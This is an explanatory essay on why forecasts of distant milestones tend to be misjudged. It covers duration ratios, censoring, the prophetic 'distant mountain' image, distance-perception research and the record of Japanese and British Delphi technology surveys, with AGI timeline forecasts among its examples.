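# Underestimating the distance to far-off technological and evolutionary milestones

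## What does it mean to underestimate the distance to a future milestone?

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will happen, and when, ten or more years ahead. Much of it concerns technology. Engineers, scientists and writers have predicted dates for commercial fusion power, artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people do, and mind uploading, which would mean running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Biologists and philosophers ask a related question about the past when they consider how long evolution should be expected to take to get from single cells to a thinking animal.

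A common complaint about technological forecasts is that they predict the right technologies but expect them too soon. For example, someone can picture a fusion plant clearly and still overlook most of the work needed to build one. The complaint may be true, but the usual evidence for it is thin. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works are anecdotal. Writers argue for it by listing a few old predictions that look prescient, or against it by listing a few that failed badly. Testing the complaint properly requires defining some terms and doing a little arithmetic.

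### The four parts of a dated forecast

A forecast with a date has four parts. The milestone is the future state that the forecaster is predicting, together with a test for whether it has arrived. The starting point is how things stand now. The path is the steps people have to take from the starting point to the milestone, and the speed is how fast the forecaster assumes they will take them.

Take a woman who plans to leave for work at 8:00 and tells a colleague that she will be there at 8:30. She has 20 kilometres to drive and expects to average 40 kilometres an hour. Each part of her forecast can go wrong by itself:

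- She turns into the car park at 8:30 exactly, but her colleague is waiting at her desk, eight minutes' walk away. They had different milestones in mind, and whether she is late depends on whose test counts.
- She thought she was ready to leave, but there is ice on the windscreen and scraping it off takes ten minutes. She had the starting point wrong and arrives at 8:40.
- A bridge has closed and the detour adds 10 kilometres. The path is longer than she thought and she arrives at 8:45.
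- The road is the one she expected, but the traffic moves at 30 kilometres an hour. She had the speed wrong and arrives at 8:40.

Errors in path and speed multiply. With both the detour and the slow traffic, she drives 30 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, which takes twice as long as she promised. The errors can also cancel out. If the detour runs along a motorway where she averages 60, she arrives at 8:30 despite misjudging both. A correct date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster judged the path and speed well.

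The path to a far-off technology is often the hardest part to judge. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, separate goals that need grind from goals that need insight. Grind is work that people can finish with enough labour and resources, and forecasters can often predict it quite well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when someone will have it.

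MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells an example from mathematics in one of its articles. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. He said that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, but none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of 2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. Hilbert had the order backwards, even though he could state all three milestones exactly.

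### Foreshortening and the duration ratio

To foreshorten is to judge the time to a milestone to be shorter than it turns out to be. The duration ratio measures by how much:

duration ratio = actual time to the milestone ÷ forecast time

The forecast time, or forecast horizon, runs from the day someone makes a forecast to the date they predict. The duration ratio is the actual time divided by the forecast time, so the driver who promised 30 minutes and took 45 has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster underestimated the distance, and below 1 means they overestimated it. The ratio measures the error relative to the forecast time, so it can be used to compare short and long forecasts. An event that arrives five years late has a ratio of 1.5 if the forecast was for ten years, but only 1.1 if it was for fifty.

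The ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to average. If one forecaster predicts half the true time and another predicts double, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. Those errors look equal and opposite, but their ordinary average is 1.25. The geometric mean (the square root of the two ratios multiplied together) is 1, which seems fairer. A plain average of duration ratios slightly above 1 is therefore poor evidence of foreshortening.

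Foreshortening differs from overconfidence, which means giving too narrow a range. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a survey of research on how people estimate the length of tasks, describes students who gave a minimum and a maximum time for a programming assignment. They were supposed to be 99% sure of each limit, so about 2% of them should have fallen outside their own range, but 43% did. Their ranges were far too narrow, but that figure alone doesn't show whether theyNeeded more time than the maximum or less than the minimum. A group whose misses fell evenly on both sides would be badly overconfident without foreshortening. Someone can also foreshorten the distance while giving a wide enough range, for example by predicting "probably 15 years, but anything from 5 to 60" for a milestone that takes 40.

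When a predicted milestone never happens, the forecaster was wrong about whether it would happen rather than how far away it was, and the duration ratio has no value because there is no actual time to use as the numerator. The ratio also has no value when someone predicts that something will never happen and it does, because the forecast named no time. Armstrong and colleagues quote one such forecast, by a Boeing engineer who declared that there would never be a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People still waiting for a milestone can't tell "never" from "not yet", so it may stay unclear for a very long time whether a forecast was foreshortened or predicted something impossible.

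### What the forecast date stands for

A single predicted date can express several different beliefs. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with an imagined log of 1,000 drives to work, most of which took about half an hour and a few of which took much longer. Given that log, there are at least four reasonable answers to the question "How long does the drive take?"

| What the answer means | Minutes | Share of drives that take longer |
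| --- | --- | --- |
| The most likely time (the mode) | 30 | about 70% |
| The time with a 50% chance (the median) | about 37 | 50% |
| A time the driver is 90% sure of | 55 | 10% |
| A time the driver is 99% sure of | about 70 | 1% |

A driver who predicts the most likely travel time will arrive later than predicted on about seven mornings in ten without having misjudged anything. If the time to a new technology has the same lopsided distribution, and forecasters name the most likely year, then most of their forecasts will be too early even if they know the odds perfectly.

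People rarely explain what kind of estimate they are giving, and often they could not. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers what they had meant by an estimate they had just made, 37% said the time the work would take with no unexpected problems, 27% the most likely time, 5% the median and 9% a safe figure that they were very likely to meet. The other 22% did not know. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* that textbooks and research papers also frequently use "effort estimate" without clarifying whether it means the most likely effort, the planned effort or the budgeted effort. Plans, budgets and deadlines are decisions. Someone may set a deadline early to hurry people along or late to be safe, so missing it does not necessarily show that anyone misjudged how long the work would take.

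Forecasts of human-level AI, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), have the same problem. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note, points out that "two years" cannot be an average if the speaker allows any chance that AGI never comes, because that chance makes the average infinite or undefined. The note's guess is that most people mean the median.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, shows how much the choice matters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the group's modal, or most likely, year for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. When the group released new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with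 new medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. By January 2026, Lifland's median had moved to the start of 2035, which is about three and a half years later than his earlier median but eight years later than the scenario's 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland allowed that one could debate whether the scenario's "most likely" timeline meant the median or the mode.

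Other dates depend on a condition. Suppose a laboratory predicts a working fusion plant in 20 years on a certain budget, and the government then pays only half. If there is no plant after 20 years, the forecast hasn't been tested, because its condition wasn't met. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, gives its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and one survey that MIRI cites asked experts to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. Anyone who quotes such a date without its condition is attributing to the forecaster a prediction they didn't make.

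### Censoring

Even with clear dates, the record of past forecasts is incomplete, because some milestones have not arrived yet and nobody knows when they will. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose that in 2000 four people each forecast that a different milestone is 20 years away.

| Milestone | True time | Arrives in | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 years | 2010 | 0.5 |
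| B | 15 years | 2015 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 years | 2030 | 1.5 |
| D | 40 years | 2040 | 2.0 |

Someone who scores the forecasts in 2020 finds that only A and B have arrived. Their mean duration ratio is 0.625, and the forecasters look like pessimists. In 2030 C joins them and the mean rises to about 0.92. In 2040, with all four in, it is about 1.19, and now the same people seem to have foreshortened the distance. (By the geometric mean the final figure is about 1.03, so in truth they hardly leaned either way.)

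The scorer of 2020 could have done better. Twenty years have passed without C or D, so both of their ratios must be above 1. The scorer can therefore correctly count two forecasts that named too late a date and two that named too early a date, even though nobody yet knows how large the errors for C and D will be. This method works only after the due date. In 2012, the scorer has one early arrival and three open cases whose ratios are known only to exceed 0.6.

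Weather forecasters face this problem when they judge predictions of when a cyclone will form before every cyclone has formed. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2025), in *When will it happen?*, warn that leaving out cases where the cyclone has not yet formed can bias an evaluation and lead people to prefer the wrong forecasting method. They recommend scoring rules that include these cases and assess each forecast over the period observed so far.

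Censoring hides late arrivals, which makes forecasters look more accurate, or more pessimistic, than they are. Leaving out jobs that were never started has the opposite effect. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a job when they think it will be quick. A couple who expect repainting the kitchen cabinets to take weeks may decide to keep the old finish, and then nobody learns whether their estimate was right. Optimistic estimates are therefore overrepresented among finished jobs, and anyone who studies only completed projects will find some underestimation for this reason alone.

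### Vague and shifting milestones

We can tell whether a forecast underestimated the distance to a milestone only if we agree on when the milestone arrived. Muehlhauser found that nobody can score many old long-range forecasts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored because it gives a number and a year. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet could make that forecast true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

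The duration ratio depends heavily on what counts as "wide access." The midpoint of the 1964 forecast's window is 1981, 17 years after the forecast. A scorer who decides that wide access came in 1975 gets a ratio of about 0.65, while one who chooses 2005 gets about 2.4. The same forecast therefore overestimates the distance under one definition and underestimates it under the other. The distance is undefined until someone specifies what "wide access" means.

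A definition that starts out clear can also change later. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy* lists "moving targets" among the problems of judging software estimates. If a customer changes the order halfway through, the finished program is not the one the developer estimated. With distant technologies, the forecasters themselves may change the definition. The AI Futures Project's chart of Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018 draws on forecasts about machines matching human intelligence, about a "point of no return", and about automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The group lists these sources openly, but a line through them partly reflects changes in what was being forecast.

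Armstrong and colleagues argue that scorers should judge a prediction as it was originally written and ignore the forecaster's later clarifications, because people edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along.

### Is there a general tendency?

A 1989 survey avoids nearly all of these difficulties. David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion, a clearly defined milestone that was reached in 1997. According to MIRI's figures, one person named the right year, 13 named years from 1992 to 1995, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said never. The duration ratios range from about 2.7 for the earliest year named to about 0.12 for the latest. Participants who overestimated the distance outnumbered those who underestimated it by about two to one.

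That result comes from one survey about one game, and research on ordinary tasks is also mixed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism across the studies they reviewed, but among software projects of at least 100 work hours the median overrun was about 20%. Neither result is strong evidence about forecasts that span decades. If people generally underestimate the distance to milestones, duration ratios should be consistently above 1 across fields when scorers use median dates and fixed milestones and allow for censoring. Alternatively, the direction of the error may depend on the kind of milestone, with some kinds regularly arriving later than forecast and others earlier.

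## What does the picture of a distant mountain explain, and where does it fail?

The idea that people can see a far-off goal clearly but misjudge the distance to it is older than technological forecasting. Christian commentators used it to explain why biblical prophecies seem to place side by side events that turned out to be centuries apart, an effect known as prophetic foreshortening. Technology forecasters now use very similar images, though they may have come to them independently.

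### From prophecy to technology

In the 24th chapter of Matthew's gospel, the disciples ask Jesus when the temple in Jerusalem will fall and what will be the sign of the end of the world. He describes a time of great suffering and says that the sun will go dark immediately afterwards. The Romans destroyed the temple about forty years later, but the sun did not go dark. In *Matthew 24*, part of his eighteenth-century commentary on the New Testament, the Lutheran scholar Bengel admitted that this looks like a great leap. He answered that a prophecy resembles a landscape painting, which shows the houses, paths and bridges in the foreground distinctly but squeezes the far valleys and mountains into a narrow space, although they are really a long way apart. Bengel thought the disciples had combined the two events in their question, and that this was why they went on to announce that the end was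 near.

Clarence Larkin, an American Baptist pastor of the early twentieth century, replaced the painting with a mountain range in *Mountain Peaks Of Prophecy*. He wrote that the Old Testament prophets saw future events as peaks of a single mountain. Some peaks were the birth of Jesus, the crucifixion and Pentecost, and others were the Antichrist and the return and reign of Christ. In his account, the prophets could not see the valley between these two groups, the age of the Church, which had lasted more than 1,900 years by Larkin's time. His own generation could see the valley because it looked at the range from the side. Similarly, anyone who looks back at an old forecast can see a gap that the forecaster could not.

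Preachers still use the image. In The Pastor's Workshop's *The Mountain Range & The Prophetic Perspective* (2019), one recalls that Mount Wilson looked like a single mountain from his street in Pasadena, but anyone who set out to climb it found about five ridges, each higher than the last, with valleys in between.

These writers assumed the prophecies were true and used the picture to reconcile them with the time that had passed, not to test them. Bengel even let "immediately" cover the whole period from the fall of Jerusalem to the end of the world, which had already lasted nearly seventeen centuries when he wrote. On that reading, no delay could ever count against the prediction. A technology forecaster can make the same move by saying that the summit is still there, only further off than it looked. This is a good reason to hold forecasters to what they first wrote, as Armstrong and colleagues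 advise.

The technology forecaster Paul Saffo put this idea into a maxim: "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance." According to SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo "Best Strategy is Ready, Fire, Steer"* (2007), it opened a collection of quotations about foresight in October 2006. Hsu Untied's *Paul Saffo, Forecaster and Futurist* explains that a technological change can seem obvious on the horizon and still take an extremely long time to arrive.

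That explanation covers only half of what Saffo believed. In his talk *Embracing Uncertainty*, Saffo (2008) tied the maxim to the claim that new technologies follow an S-curve, advancing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. People expect a straight line, so in his view they overestimate short-term change and underestimate long-term change. The maxim is therefore poor support for the idea that all forecasts come too early, since its best-known user thought long-range expectations tend to err the other way.

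Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, returned to the image of mountains in *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's AI Podcast. Fridman asked what it would take to build an AI system like the one in the film *Her*. LeCun said he could name the first two obstacles but didn't know how many came after them. He compared this to seeing the first mountain without knowing whether there were 50 more behind it. The mountain he was trying to climb was getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies learn by the age of eight or nine months that objects fall. He suggested that the image might explain why earlier AI researchers had been too optimistic.

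LeCun's claim is weaker than it may sound. If nobody knows how many mountains there are, there could be 50 or two. That is a reason to give a wide range of dates, but predicting a late date requires further evidence that there are many mountains.

### Hidden valleys, bunched peaks and false summits

The picture also makes several different mistakes look like one. Suppose a hiker in Pasadena looks at Mount Wilson after breakfast and says she will reach the top by noon.

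She may not know that the trail drops into a canyon, so her plan leaves out the climb back up. This is omitted work, an error about the path. Or she may have a map that shows every ridge, but allow ten minutes between the last two because they seem to touch when seen from the street. The walk takes two hours. Her list of steps is complete, but she has compressed an interval. She may also mistake the first ridge for the top, reach it at noon as planned, and find higher ground behind it. Climbers call this a false summit, and it is an error about the milestone.

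LeCun's own example is one of omitted work. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped to write a program called the General Problem Solver, which searched for a sequence of steps from the start of a puzzle to its solution. But as LeCun says, the difficulty of most interesting problems grows exponentially. If there are ten possible moves at every step, a five-step puzzle has 100,000 possible sequences, and a machine that tries a million a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. A twenty-step puzzle has 100 billion billion sequences, and the same machine needs about three million years. The real program did better than this by using rules of thumb to skip unpromising moves, but it never became a general problem solver. Someone who had seen it solve only short puzzles could easily have missed how much work remained.

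Robot cars illustrate how people compress the time between events. In *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote*, Cannon (2008) records Saffo's remark that people looking ahead tend to push all the exciting things together, whereas history has long dull stretches. Saffo's favourite case at the time was the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars across the Mojave Desert. In 2004 only four cars got off the starting line and none finished. A year later all 23 started and five finished. Saffo saw this as a turning point and expected cheap sensors to bring a "robot takeoff" at the end of the 2000s.

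He gave no test for a robot takeoff, so nobody can work out a duration ratio for it. Driverless taxis are easier to date. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020, fifteen years after the race. Many people in 2005 could have named both events and put them in the right order, but the hard part was guessing how long the gap would be. They had surely overlooked some of the work too, since a delay can have more than one cause. Underestimating the gap between two events can also make the earlier one look too far away. A forecaster who dates the taxis correctly but assumes the race must come shortly before them will date the race years too late.

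Chess was a false summit for early AI researchers, many of whom thought that a machine that could beat the best human players would have something close to general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could do almost nothing except play chess. In a 1989 survey of computer chess participants, most expected this victory to take longer than it did. A person could therefore overestimate the distance to the chess milestone and still underestimate the distance to human-level AI, by assuming that chess was the last milestone.

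### Do people misjudge real landscapes this way?

All of these images assume that people looking across a real landscape underestimate the distance to the far side. Psychologists have tested this, mostly over tens of metres, and found that whether people underestimate or overestimate the distance depends on what lies in between.

Sinai, Ooi and He (1998), in *Terrain influences the accurate judgment of distance*, found that people judged distances accurately over continuous, even ground, but less accurately when a gap or a change of surface interrupted it. *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles* gives the range of accurate judgment as up to 20 metres. According to Feria, Braunstein and Andersen (2003), in *Judging distance across texture discontinuities*, a volunteer outdoors looked at a target, turned through 90 degrees, and then either walked the same distance blindfolded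 or directed an experimenter to place another object equally far away. When a gap half a metre deep and 1.3 metres wide crossed the ground, people overestimated the distance. When the surface changed between grass and concrete, they underestimated it, whichever surface was nearer.

The one literal valley in these experiments had the opposite effect from the valleys in the analogy. But the volunteers could see the gap in front of them, while Larkin's prophets did not know that their valley existed. Experiments that hide part of the ground are a closer match. Feria and colleagues report two studies of this kind, one with a simulated brick wall and one with a black box or a black cloth. In both, people who matched distances judged the target to be nearer than they did when they could see all the ground. Perhaps people judge a distance to be longer when they can see an obstacle in the way, but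 partly leave out ground they can't see. The evidence for this is thin. One of the two research teams also tested changes of surface, which shortened people's estimates when they matched the distance but not when they walked it.

The effect can also be very small. In the first experiment Feria and colleagues ran themselves, four students judged the distance between two poles on a computer-generated plain. The average judgement was 341 centimetres when the ground had one texture throughout and 334 when it had two, a difference of about 2%. They suggest that people leave out a narrow strip of ground next to the boundary. But the simulated distances were 923 and 1,229 centimetres, so even when nothing interrupted the ground, the students' judgements averaged less than a third of the true distance. This larger error fits Bengel's flattened painting much better than Larkin's hidden valley.

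Norman, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The visual perception of long outdoor distances*, looked for the same flattening on a real pavement. They put a cone 17 metres from each of 16 people, who then told an experimenter where to place five more cones so that all the gaps looked equal. On average, the gaps grew with distance. One observer, whose results were typical of many, made the farthest gap 2.6 times as long as the first, and to that person the two looked the same. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's judgements:

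perceived distance = K × (actual distance)ⁿ

K is a constant that differs from person to person. If n is 1, something twice as far away looks twice as far away. The median n was about 0.9, so something ten times as far away looked only about eight times as far.

Half of the 16 people were fairly accurate, though, and the results of earlier studies conflict. In a 1955 experiment, airmen divided stretches of up to 274 metres into halves or thirds with an average error of only about 3%. Norman and colleagues suspect that the airmen had learned to estimate ranges in military training.

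Very little of this research covers the distances at which people look at mountains. Higashiyama and Shimono (1994), in *How accurate is size and distance perception for very far terrestrial objects*, asked people to estimate the distance to objects between 1.1 and 15.3 kilometres away. Individuals differed greatly, but on average their estimates rose in proportion to the true distance, so n was 1 and the farther intervals were not compressed. Proportional estimates can still be wrong, as when a person halves every distance.

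The "clear view" in Saffo's maxim can also be taken literally. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, cite a 1967 experiment in which people looked at a disc 18.3 metres away. They underestimated the distance in clear air, at 10.9 metres, and overestimated it in fog, at 21.9. Dividing the true distance by the estimate, as one does for a duration ratio, gives about 1.7 in clear air and 0.84 in fog.

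Those people stated their estimates aloud, which is rather unreliable. Dong and colleagues instead had volunteers in virtual reality move a ball until it seemed as far away as the target. Fog still made the target look farther, but by 26% at most. In their first experiment, people underestimated distances beyond 15 metres even in fog, though by less than in clear air. The maxim is therefore good advice about eyesight, at least over short distances.

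Steep ground has the reverse effect. In the experiments reported in *Distances appear different on hills*, people judged distances up or down a steep hill to be longer than the same distances on flat ground, perhaps because they considered the effort of walking them.

Research on sight supports parts of the mountain picture, but someone who predicts a year for fusion power is not judging a distance they can see. How people judge distance along the ground is therefore at most a hint about how they estimate decades.

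### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a mountain, a technological goal often moves as people approach it. In EDUCAUSE's *Paul Saffo Interview*, Saffo calls the personal computer "a moving target". This makes an old forecast of when most households would own one as hard to score as the 1964 forecast of "wide access" to stored data.

The distance to a mountain is also fixed before anyone sets out, and a surveyor can measure it from afar, but the time to a milestone depends partly on what people decide to do. A government can double a research budget or cancel it, and better tools can speed up the work. If investors stay away because forecasters expect a technology to take 40 years, the forecast may even help cause the delay.

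The route to a milestone can also change. Saffo recalls that forecasts of a networked world once sounded far more outlandish than forecasts about CD-ROMs, the discs used for encyclopedias and other reference works. Yet the World Wide Web became part of ordinary life, while the discs became a curiosity. Someone who had listed every obstacle to putting a library on discs would have learned little about when people would be able to read one at home. The mountain picture fits this kind of change poorly, because a hiker may discover a shortcut but will rarely see a railway built to the summit during the climb. Many teams also usually work on a technology at once, and the milestone arrives when the first of them reaches it, so an obstacle that stops one team for ten years may not delay the milestone at all.

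The most serious difference is that a person who sees a mountain knows that it exists. Bengel and Larkin were similarly sure of the events they were trying to date, because they believed God had promised them. Engineers have no such promise, and can describe in great detail a machine that nobody will ever manage to build, or make steady progress by a method that can't reach the goal, like a monkey that climbs a tree to get to the moon. The mountain picture fails in these cases because the route never reaches the goal, so there is no remaining distance to underestimate.

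## How have long-range forecasts of technology turned out?

The largest record of long-range technology forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has asked experts about the coming thirty years roughly every five years since 1971. Reviewers have since checked more than 4,000 of the answers. Researchers elsewhere have scored smaller sets, from a British government survey to the predictions of science-fiction writers. Most of them checked whether the predicted things had happened, but very few recorded how early or late they came.

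### How a Delphi survey works

The Japanese forecasts come from Delphi surveys, in which organisers put the same questions to a group of experts at least twice and show them the group's earlier answers between rounds. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the usual form, in which the panellists stay anonymous and the organisers take the average of the last round as the group's judgement. Anonymity lets a junior biologist disagree with a famous one without embarrassment.

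Suppose that in 1977 five experts are asked when a treatment will stop cancer from spreading, and they answer 1985, 1990, 1993, 2005 and 2020. The organisers send everyone a list of the answers with the middle one, the median, marked as 1993. The most optimistic expert sees that no one else chose a date as early as hers and moves to 1990. The most pessimistic moves to 2005. The median is still 1993, but the range has shrunk from 35 years to 15. The experts now agree more closely, although none has learned anything new about cancer.

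Something similar happens in real surveys. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that seeing other people's answers in the second round of Japan's tenth survey narrowed the spread of dates for about half the topics. It moved the median for only about a fifth of them, typically to a date two or three years later.

### Japan's 70 per cent

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how twelve expert panels reviewed the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992. The panels judged that about 70% of the topics had come true fully or partly. Yokoo works at NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, and the panels were part of its ninth survey, so the institute was evaluating its own work.

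The split between fully and partly realized forecasts matters more than their total. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* reports this split, based on checks that experts made about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
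| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Only one topic in ten from the 1992 survey had fully come true by 2009. "Partly" was a generous category that included topics that had happened only in part or only from some points of view. In 2009 the panels gave this mark to tourist trips around the earth by spaceship, when a handful of very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station. They also gave it to a topic about explaining how individuals age and using that knowledge in anti-ageing therapy.

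Full successes could have fallen from 28% to 10% without the experts becoming worse forecasters. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that later surveys asked more often about the widespread use of a technology, which made up 27% of topics in the 1992 survey and 19% in 1971. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often choose "partly". Some of the unrealised topics were also not yet due, because the experts were forecasting up to 30 years ahead and assessors checked the results after about 20.

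Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows as a survey gets older, but about 30% of topics stay unrealised however long the assessors wait. She concludes that these topics are either impossible within a few decades or have become obsolete. Topics that are never realised have no duration ratio.

In a newer check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), assessors again judged about 70% of topics fully or partly realised. The survey covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the earlier panels had marked unrealised. This time the assessors first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then sent the doubtful cases to a network of specialists, and finally had experienced forecasters review the verdicts. NISTEP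 published its full report as Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

The results varied a good deal by field. Yokoo reports that forecasts in health, medicine, life science, the environment and security did well when partial successes counted, that information technology had a high share of full successes, and that transport and energy did poorly. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, likewise conclude that the surveys are useful for showing the direction of technology, but more so in some fields than others.

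Technical difficulty was the most common reason that topics went unrealised, and it accounted for more than three quarters of those in medicine and health care. In energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, cost was also a major obstacle. In 1992 the experts expected a working method for disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009, and the panels blamed its absence on a social problem.

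In communications, a rival technology often met the need first. Experts in the 1992 survey expected an international network of ISDN lines, a digital form of telephone line, to reach almost every country by 2004. It never did, because other technologies were used instead. It would be odd to say that those experts underestimated the distance to the ISDN network, since nobody is still trying to build it. Experts in 1987 expected electronic newspapers to reach subscribers by satellite or terrestrial broadcast by 2001, and the assessors attributed the failure of that forecast to low demand.

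### Dates that slipped and dates that came early

The assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones. Yokoo explains that it is sometimes hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. But the Japanese surveys often repeated a topic, so one can see how its predicted date changed from one survey to another.

| Topic | 1971 survey | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
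| Preventing cancer from spreading | not asked | 1993 | 1999 or 2003 | 2002 or 2005 | 2007 or 2011 |
| Traffic control across a large city | 1983 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 2003 |
| Nationwide emergency medical system | 1986 | 1990 | 1997 | not listed | 2003 |

The later surveys give two dates for cancer because the organisers asked two groups about it. In 1992 the life science group forecast 2007 and the medical group forecast 2011.

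Each new survey of experts forecast a later date for the prevention of metastasis. Between 1977 and 1992, a span of 15 years, the earlier of the two forecast dates moved 14 years later. At the end of 2009 the panels still judged the milestone unrealised. By then 32 years had passed since the 1977 experts forecast a wait of 16, so their duration ratio (the actual wait divided by the forecast wait) was already above 2. The ninth survey forecast that the technique would arrive in 2023 and come into general clinical use in 2032.

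The forecast date for the emergency medical system also moved later from survey to survey, but Japan has largely built the system, so repeated postponement is weak evidence that a technology will never arrive. The wording of the topic changed between surveys, and by 1992 it was about ambulances exchanging information with hospitals.

The solar cell forecasts are harder to interpret because part of the apparent delay comes from changes in the milestone itself. In 1971 the experts expected cell materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and researchers developed them. In 1987 and 1992 the topic was large cells of the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, a cheap form without a crystal structure. The forecast date moved from 1998 to 2004, and the panels marked the topic unrealised. The ninth survey then covered low-cost thin-film cells without specifying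 the material.

Cloning arrived earlier than experts forecast. The sixth survey asked when scientists would be able to clone livestock from somatic cells, which are ordinary body cells rather than eggs or sperm, and the experts said 2015. Dolly the sheep had already been born when they answered, and scientists announced her birth shortly afterwards, in February 1997. The forecast was about 18 years too late. The respondents of 1971 had come closer. They expected a way of cloning laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000, which gives a duration ratio of about 0.9 if a sheep counts as a laboratory animal.

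Yokoo blames the survey method for the missed forecast. A median hides the views of the few people who expect a breakthrough, and a second round encourages them to move toward the majority view. That may be right, but it would take the individual answers to show whether anyone in the sixth survey expected Dolly.

Developments fairly often came earlier than forecast. Assessors judged that 20% to 30% of the topics due after the date of their check had already come true, at least in part. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics due after 2010, and the panels counted 29 of them as fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. They counted only one or two in energy and in space. Yokoo suspects that experts put life science topics far in the future out of habit.

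Many of the early arrivals in these figures would disappear under a stricter test of what counts as realised, and some might turn into late ones. The panels named 13 topics from 1992 that had arrived more than five years early, and all were only partly realised. One was "artificial intelligence technology that mimics" human thought processes. It was forecast for 2017, and the panels judged it partly realised in 2009.

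### The British survey and experts with a stake

British forecasts did much worse. The government's Technology Foresight Programme, launched in 1994, included a Delphi survey of experts. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme: An assessment of expert estimates*, found that the experts had expected about two thirds of the survey's statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006.

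This is stronger evidence of foreshortening than the Japanese totals, because Brandes selected statements whose forecast dates had passed and allowed them two extra years. It also puts a lower limit on the errors. If experts in 1994 expected something in 2004 and it had not come by 2006, their duration ratio was above 1.2, or above 2 if they had expected it in 2000.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between the two countries. The Japanese assessors waited about 20 years, while the British check came after about 12. A looser definition of "partly" can also move a total by tens of percentage points. The Royal Society complained that the British exercise had exceptionally tight timetables, poor briefing and panels that had to reach conclusions before fully analysing their data. Haste could explain careless dates, but carelessness should cause errors in both directions,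 and most of these dates were wrong in the same direction.

More likely, the experts predicted dates that were too early because they had something to gain. A materials scientist who tells a government programme that a new alloy is eight years away makes a better case for funding than one who says 30. Researchers call this strategic optimism. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since people who choose to spend their careers on a technology tend to believe in it anyway.

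Tichy (2004), in *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, examined an Austrian Delphi survey whose respondents had rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who rated themselves most expert were the most optimistic, and people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. He attributed the optimism to personal involvement and to underestimating the problems of bringing a technology into use. He recommended panels that mix people with different levels of expertise.

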